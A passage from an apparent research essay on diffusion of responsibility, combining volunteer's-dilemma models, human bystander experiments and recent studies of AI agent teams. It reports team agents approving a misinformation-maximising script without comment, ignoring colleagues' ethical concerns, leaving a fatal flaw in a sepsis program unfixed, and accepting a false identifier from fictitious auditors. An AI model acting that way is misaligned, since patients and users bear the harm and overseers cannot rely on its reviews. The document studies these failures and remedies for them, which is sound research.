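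The model assumes that agents can do their tasks, so if agent 2 has crashed, the equation can represent this only as a missing intention. This is a serious limitation when the plan relies on a single agent, since a crash is one of the main ways the plan could fail.

### One agent or ten

A designated agent can't excuse its silence by saying it expected someone else to act. It also has a good reason to act, because the designation selects an equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma in which that agent acts and the others rely on it. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that the game's only equilibria without randomising are of this kind.

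Suppose the designated agent still fails 5% of the time. The records are then lost in 5% of incidents, and the expected total is 14.5, with 5 from the harm and 9.5 from raising the alarm. Ten undesignated agents in the symmetric equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma lose the records 7.7% of the time, with an expected total of 30.3. If each of the ten also failed 5% of the time, and they all knew it, their figures would stay the same, because each would try to act slightly more often to compensate.

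Designation therefore does better on both counts here, although much of its advantage comes from avoiding duplicate alarms. If the harm is large enough, designation does worse, because undesignated agents act more often when more is at stake, while the designated agent's failure rate stays the same.

| Harm (L) | Records lost, one designated | Records lost, ten undesignated | Expected total, one designated | Expected total, ten undesignated |
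|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 7.7% | 14.5 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.6% | 59.5 | 46.0 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 509.5 | 58.2 |

The ten undesignated agents lose the records less often once the harm exceeds about 148, and their expected total is lower once it exceeds about 685. These figures assume that each agent counts the whole harm and that the agents act independently.

The table also assumes that the other nine never act when one agent is in charge. At a harm of 100 they would not act even if they could, because the designated agent fails only 5% of the time, which makes their expected loss 5, less than the cost of 10 for acting. At a harm of 1,000 the expected loss is 50, so some of them would act. If they kept their alarms and randomised as in the volunteer's dilemma, the records would be lost about 0.8% of the time, and the expected total would fall to 34.1, lower than for either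 arrangement in the table.

This is a strong reason not to pursue procedures without diffusion for their own sake. A backup is useful only if it can still prevent the harm after the designated agent fails, and that ability makes it a second responsible agent. The hospital would have to disable nine working alarms to leave one agent solely responsible in Naumov and Tao's sense. A team plan lets it assign the task to one agent without disabling any. Diffusion among the programs may also matter little if one organisation runs them all, since Jiang and Naumov think responsibility for the acts of artificial agents should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

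Another arrangement, with a lower expected total, is to name a deputy that acts only if it sees that the designated agent has not. If each fails 5% of the time, independently of the other, the records are lost in 0.25% of incidents and the expected total is 10.2. If both stay silent, both are responsible, and neither can use the other as an excuse, because the designated agent had the task and the deputy knew that the designated agent had failed.

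The designated agent may leave the alarm to the deputy, as can happen when agents take turns, because its own expected cost is then 5 instead of 10. The loss rate then rises back to 5%. The hospital could prevent this by charging the designated agent more than 5 for staying silent. An agent that also counted the deputy's cost would raise the alarm without this charge, because the expected total cost would be 10 if it raised the alarm and 14.5 if it stayed silent.

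Political scientists have studied the same problem in human organisations. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models how many agents an official should assign to one task when the agents choose how much effort to make. Earlier work took their behaviour as given, as the 0.25% figure does. Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* offers three hypotheses for why adding guards might make nuclear facilities less secure: one flaw can disable all the guards, the guards may leave the work to each other, or people may take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of the three.

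Shared flaws are a particular concern with AI agents. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even an imperfect AI system can make a laboratory safer as an extra check on people, mainly because it makes different mistakes than they do. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that AI supervisors built on the same kind of model as the agents they monitor can inherit the same biases. If a shared flaw accounts for three of the five percentage points in each agent's failure rate, adding the deputy reduces the loss rate only from 5% to about 3%. A human deputy, or one running a different model, could reduce it much further.

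When several alarms are necessary, the hospital must also decide how many agents to name. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes the general game, in which volunteers bear a loss even if too few others join them. The table gives the results for m = 4 if each named agent fails 5% of the time and the unnamed agents stay silent. The last column shows how much one named agent's alarm reduces the expected harm if the other named agents try to act.

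| Agents named | Records lost | Expected total | Reduction from one agent's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 56.5 | 85.7 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 49.8 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 57.2 | 2.1 |

Naming one spare agent is worthwhile, and each of the five still has a reason to act, because 17.1 exceeds the cost of 10. Naming six would be safer if they all followed instructions, but each could expect the other five to raise enough alarms and would again have a reason to stay silent.

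## What experiments with people and AI agents show

The case for naming agents in advance depends on the claim that agents hold back when others have the same duty. Psychologists have tested this claim on people since the 1960s. The tests on AI agents are more recent and harder to interpret, because most of them both add agents and divide up the work.

### The seizure experiment

According to a newspaper report, at least 38 people witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and none intervened. Commentators blamed apathy. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suggested instead that each witness held back because there were other witnesses. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, cite later research that makes it unclear whether any neighbours heard her cries and failed to call the police, but the experiment that the report inspired doesn't depend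 on whether the report was accurate.

In an experiment by Darley and Latané, each New York University student sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems over an intercom with other voices, which were recordings. One of the voices began to have what sounded like an epileptic seizure, asked for help and choked, and the line went dead after 125 seconds. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure. As in the hospital when m = 1, one report was enough, and nobody could find out what the others were doing.

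| People able to help | Students tested | Reported before the line went dead | Average time | Chance that at least one would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for n people acting independently, $1-(1-P)^n$, where P is the share who reported the seizure in time.

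A student who believed that four others could help was much less likely to report the seizure than one who believed she was alone. The victim was about as likely to get help before the line went dead in either case, because more people might provide it in the larger group, but help took longer to come. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with none of those who thought there were four others.

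The estimate for five people is very imprecise because it comes from only 13 students, four of whom reported the seizure in time. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 9% to 61%, so the chance that at least one of five people would help could be anywhere from 38% to 99%.

One can also compare the results with the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma. If the students who thought that one other person could help were indifferent between reporting and waiting, c/L was about 0.38. The equilibrium then predicts that 21% would report in a group of five, with a 30% chance that nobody would. The actual figure was 31%, which implies a 16% chance that nobody would report. Like the players in Goeree and colleagues' laboratory games, the students helped less often in larger groups, but the drop was smaller than the equilibrium predicts.

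Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders might hold back because they feel less responsible, expect less blame, or assume that somebody else is already helping. The last reason is a belief about p, while the first two are closer to the equal-shares rule. The experiment can't separate these reasons, because adding bystanders strengthens all of them.

The students' own accounts don't support any of these reasons. Those who believed others were listening said they had been aware of them, but that this had made no difference to what they did. Many who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. If so, they are a poor model for an agent that weighs its share of a harm against the downsides of acting and concludes it should stay silent.

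The students also made little use of evidence about who else was listening. In one version, the other bystander said he was an undergraduate preparing for medical school and sometimes worked in an emergency ward. Relying on him would have been more reasonable than relying on a stranger, but all five students in this version reported the seizure.

### What happens to the victim

Later studies confirmed that people help less often when others are present. Barleben and O’Mahony describe a 1981 review by Latané and Nida, in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) also described a large body of research with this result. According to *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, meta-analysis has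 shown that the effect is weaker when the situation is dangerous, the attacker is present or helping carries a physical risk.

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported an experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

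If two people acted independently at these rates, the woman's chance of getting help from at least one of them would be 12% with the small man and 64% with the large one. A second bystander would therefore make her much worse off in the milder case and better off in the dangerous one. In the seizure experiment, the victim's chance stayed about the same, but that result falls between these two, so it would be a mistake to generalise from it.

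*Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) directly studied a victim's chances of getting help, using CCTV footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage included conflicts that the police never heard about, which matters because a bystander who calms a fight quickly may keep it out of police records.

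This result could hold even if each person is unlikely to help. If twenty people act independently and each has an 11% chance of intervening, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. But people in a street can see each other, so they probably don't act independently. Once one person steps in, others may find it safer or easier to join. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* cites further CCTV research in which bystanders calmed aggression more successfully when the group was larger and its members coordinated.

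The street is therefore closer to the version of the hospital case in which agents act in turn and can see earlier alarms. Stopping a fight may also take several people, in which case extra bystanders help to make up the number needed. Philpot and colleagues did not vary the size of the crowd, so they are cautious about causes. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* adds that the cameras covered areas with many bars and nightclubs, where alcohol may have affected how people judged the risk.

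The identity of the other bystanders matters as well as their number. In a study by Levine and Crowther that Barleben and O'Mahony describe, women said they would be more willing to stop a man attacking a woman if they were with other women, and less willing if they were with men. Group size alone therefore can't explain how willing people are to help.

### Teams that divide the work

Members of an AI team usually have separate jobs, unlike the students or the people in the street. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams that ran on the same model, using twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical standards. Ten required a consulting proposal, such as a plan to increase a regional bank's profits, and two required software.

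Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The single agents' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, but among proposals that did what the client asked, it was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

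The transcripts contain two different kinds of failure. In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them, stopped writing to them and finished the proposal without them. These agents acted but too few others did, as happens when only one agent raises an alarm and m is greater than 1.

A software team behaved more like the ten silent agents. One agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation in a news feed and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had itself developed a more balanced algorithm, but approved the script without mentioning the inconsistency. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents in such teams may check their own work less because each assumes that ethics is someone else's responsibility. That would explain the approval, but the reviewer may instead have interpreted its job narrowly, and we cannot tell from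 the transcript which explanation is right.

The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale in the consulting tasks. It nearly disappeared in a task about diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but did not change in a task about recommending news. GPT-4.1 showed no overall gap because its single agents also scored badly on ethics.

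Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting teams with between 3 and 16 agents, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how a team was organised. The teams differed in roles, hierarchy and connections as well as size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of agents.

### One agent compared with nine

Four of the same researchers then investigated why teams behave differently. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager divided the task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. Coders couldn't message each other, but they shared a workspace where they could run programs and edit files. In principle, any coder could have run the finished program, noticed that it was dangerous and corrected it.

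In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested the program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and the agents were told that a missed case was fatal. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

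No program could both catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost within the $1,000 limit. Catching 95% required treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. A program within the limit could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team about 30 times. The table shows the percentage of sepsis cases each team caught minus the percentage the ordinary team of nine caught.

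| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the ordinary team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's. The difference was much smaller for the less capable Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, but a small gap does not mean that a team was safe. The ordinary Sonnet team did nearly as well as a single agent, yet a Sonnet team with a safety lead caught about 16 percentage points more cases.

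The models ranked differently on the second task, a program that recommends 50 news articles. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Better models therefore do not consistently make better or worse teams. The gap also depends on the set-up, even for the same model and task. For Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task, it was about 15 points in Shen and colleagues' teams and 5 in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

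### Testing, discovering and fixing

To find out where the teams went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had done the following:

- **Tested** the complete program on real patient data.
- **Discovered** that it was failing to treat patients who needed treatment.
- **Tried to fix** the problem after discovering it.

The annotator also recorded whether an agent that discovered the problem said somebody else should fix it, or argued that it needed no fixing. An agent that did neither and didn't try to fix the problem counted as ignoring it.

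Each measure counts a run as a success if even one agent did the right thing, so it corresponds to the victim's chance of being helped. Adding people roughly made up for each person's reluctance in the seizure experiment, but adding agents did not do the same in the sepsis task. A Mythos team had nine agents that could test the program, yet it tested less often than a single agent, found the problem less often, and was less likely to try to fix it after finding it.

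Averaged over the five models, ordinary teams discovered the harm in 27% of runs. If the nine agents acted independently, that rate corresponds to about a 3% chance of discovery for each agent. Copies of one model with similar instructions are unlikely to be independent, so each agent's actual chance may have been higher.

Across all models, a single agent's program caught 24.1 points more sepsis cases than a team's. A regression then estimated how much of this gap testing, discovery and attempted fixes account for. Among runs with the same testing record, the gap was 18.4 points. Adding discovery reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9, so the three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction came from attempted fixes, but adding the behaviours in a different order could change how much the regression attributes to each.

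The 84% is an association, and some of it may have another explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues decided which runs used a team, but not which agents would test or fix the program. If a run went well for some other reason, an agent may also have had time to make corrections. The annotator was itself one of the five models in the experiment. It also had the count of cases the final program had missed when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its findings, though it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

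In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant. Ordinary teams discovered the harm in 7% of runs, so there were few cases in which an agent could have responded to it. A full list of 50 articles also could not meet the safety goal, which allowed at most 5% misinformation. The test set had only 45 reliable articles, so at least 10% of any full list was misinformation.

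Srinivasan and colleagues call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, by which they mean that agents in a team are less likely to act. Their evidence for this is good in the sepsis task, but it doesn't show that agents discounted their share of the harm. A coding agent told to write one part of a program may leave the rest alone because its instructions imply that it should. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be sensible, since an agent that often goes beyond its task can also cause harm.

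Asking the agents why they held back probably would not establish the reason. In experiments with pairs of agents, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that what agents said about responsibility had little connection with how they behaved. Darley and Latané had a similar problem when students denied that other bystanders had influenced them.

### Which remedies worked

The most reliable remedy in both software tasks combined a safety lead with a safety document. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed it to change any file. The manager also wrote a document describing what the system had to do to be safe and gave it to every coder. In the sepsis task, with this remedy, the teams of all five models did about as well as a single agent or better. In the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained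 8 points below the single agent.

The lead and the document seem to work differently. In the sepsis task, testing, discovering and fixing account for 76% of the improvement from a lead, but only 6% from a document. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document makes coders more cautious about their own parts but does not lead them to check the whole. A lead alone was less reliable, making no difference with Opus 4.1 in the sepsis task and raising the average safety score in the news task by only 1.5 points.

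Instructions that told every coder it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and should fix any safety problem it saw in any part, did not reliably close the gap. Telling coders to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close it either. Six forms of review also failed to do so. In these, a partner, another coder or the manager had to approve each piece of work, with or without special attention to safety.

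Of these experiments, the comparison between one responsible coder and eight comes closest to testing the ten agents. In both conditions, a responsible coder had a duty to the whole system and permission to change any part of it, and giving that duty to one coder worked better than giving it to eight. The volunteer's dilemma would lead us to expect this, since the others know who will act when one agent is named.

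Other explanations are possible. The lead's task was to check the whole system, while each of the eight responsible coders still had a part to write. A coder that finished early may have had no complete program to test. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by appointing two, four or eight coders whose only task is safety and seeing whether results get worse as the number rises.

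The result also offers limited support for Naumov and Tao's theorem about avoiding diffusion by putting one agent in charge. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorem is about who is to blame, while their experiments are about who acts. The team with a safety lead would not meet the theorem's condition, because the other coders could still fix the program, so it is more like the team plan in which one agent has the task and the rest keep their alarms.

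Reviews may fail because approving a piece of work is itself a narrow task. Shen and colleagues noticed that reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In the safety reviews, agents were told to consider the whole system but still judged one piece at a time.

A group chat helped much more with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. In volunteer's dilemma terms, a chat lets agents find out whether anyone else is dealing with the problem, but one of them still has to take it on, which Mythos agents often did and Opus 4.6 agents did not.

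In another experiment, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and giving the lead a document raised it further. With most other models, the team's score was closer to the single agent's to begin with. All of these results come from Claude models, so it is uncertain whether the same remedies would work for other developers' agents.

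### Yielding to peers

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) has a similar name but measures something else. Shehata and Li gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 a puzzle that required following three linked facts through a long log to find the right identifier. They also put a wrong identifier in the prompt. In some versions, they told the models that one, two, three or five other models would check the answer and correct any errors, but these auditors did not exist.

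Prompts that mentioned two or more auditors also claimed that they all agreed on the wrong identifier. With these prompts, GPT-5.4's accuracy on puzzles set among reports of software bugs fell from 100% to 23%. Gemini's fell less, and Claude's did not fall. A model that gave the wrong identifier had accepted a false claim from its supposed peers, rather than left a harm for them to prevent. The experiment is therefore closer to research on conformity, in which people agree with a group that is clearly mistaken.

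The version with one auditor is more relevant here because the prompt did not claim that the auditor had endorsed any answer. A model could still have made less effort if it relied on others to catch its mistakes. In eight of the nine combinations of model and puzzle set, accuracy differed by at most 4 percentage points from the version with no auditor. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one set, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. Shehata and Li conclude that the presence of others does not cause the collapse.

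The results for larger groups do not fit dilution either. In five of the six combinations that involved GPT-5.4 or Gemini, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and higher with more. Shehata and Li changed both the number of models named in the prompt and which models they were, so this pattern does not isolate the effect of group size. But anyone who argues that each extra colleague reduces effort would still need to explain it.

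### Needs that are nobody's job

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether an agent acts without being asked. In 30 of the 240 tasks, a team of two to five members needed something that was nobody's job, such as help for a struggling colleague, while the agent under test had its own work to do. Wu and colleagues counted a task only if the agent could complete it alone when given all the facts, so an agent that failed in the team had the ability to succeed.

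GPT-6 Astra scored 87% on these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 5%. Haiku scored 86% for reporting misconduct when a colleague hid or falsified a result and asked it to go along, so a general reluctance to speak up can't explain its failure to take the initiative. It seems to recognise wrongdoing that is put in front of it more readily than a task that has no owner.

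These scores suggest that the most capable models often avoid the kind of omission the hospital fears, while some cheaper models rarely do. This matters in practice because a company that runs ten agents has an obvious reason to use the cheaper ones. The scores do not show that the number of colleagues causes the omissions, because an agent working alone has the whole task and all the facts, whereas an agent in the team first has to notice the need.

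Other experiments vary the number of agents but do not measure whether AI agents leave a harm to each other:

- *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeated the seizure experiment with language-model agents, and they helped less often in larger groups. But the agents had a design meant to imitate human psychology, and the original study is famous enough that a model could reproduce its result from its training data.
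- *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found no clear trend with group size in the volunteer's dilemma, but its figures are for broken promises, and a broken promise is different from a failure to volunteer.
- *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes earlier research in which larger groups moved towards selfish behaviour in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Language models wrote the strategies, and the more profitable ones spread by imitation. The result therefore combines the effect of numbers with the effect of selection.
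- Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that six models were more willing to accept harming one person for the benefit of others after discussing it in pairs or threes. The models judged harmful acts and had no emergency to respond to.

No published experiment seems to have varied only the number of identical AI agents able to prevent a harm. Such an experiment would give every agent the whole task and the same information, tools and instructions, and one alarm would be enough to prevent the harm. It would compare a single agent with groups of different sizes, such as two, five and ten, and tell each agent how many others could act. It could also vary what the agents learn about how often the others have acted before, to test the effect of the agents' beliefs.

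An experiment would have to measure both how often each agent acts and how often at least one does, because copies that all make the same choice fail to prevent the harm far more often than independent agents that each raise the alarm at the same rate.
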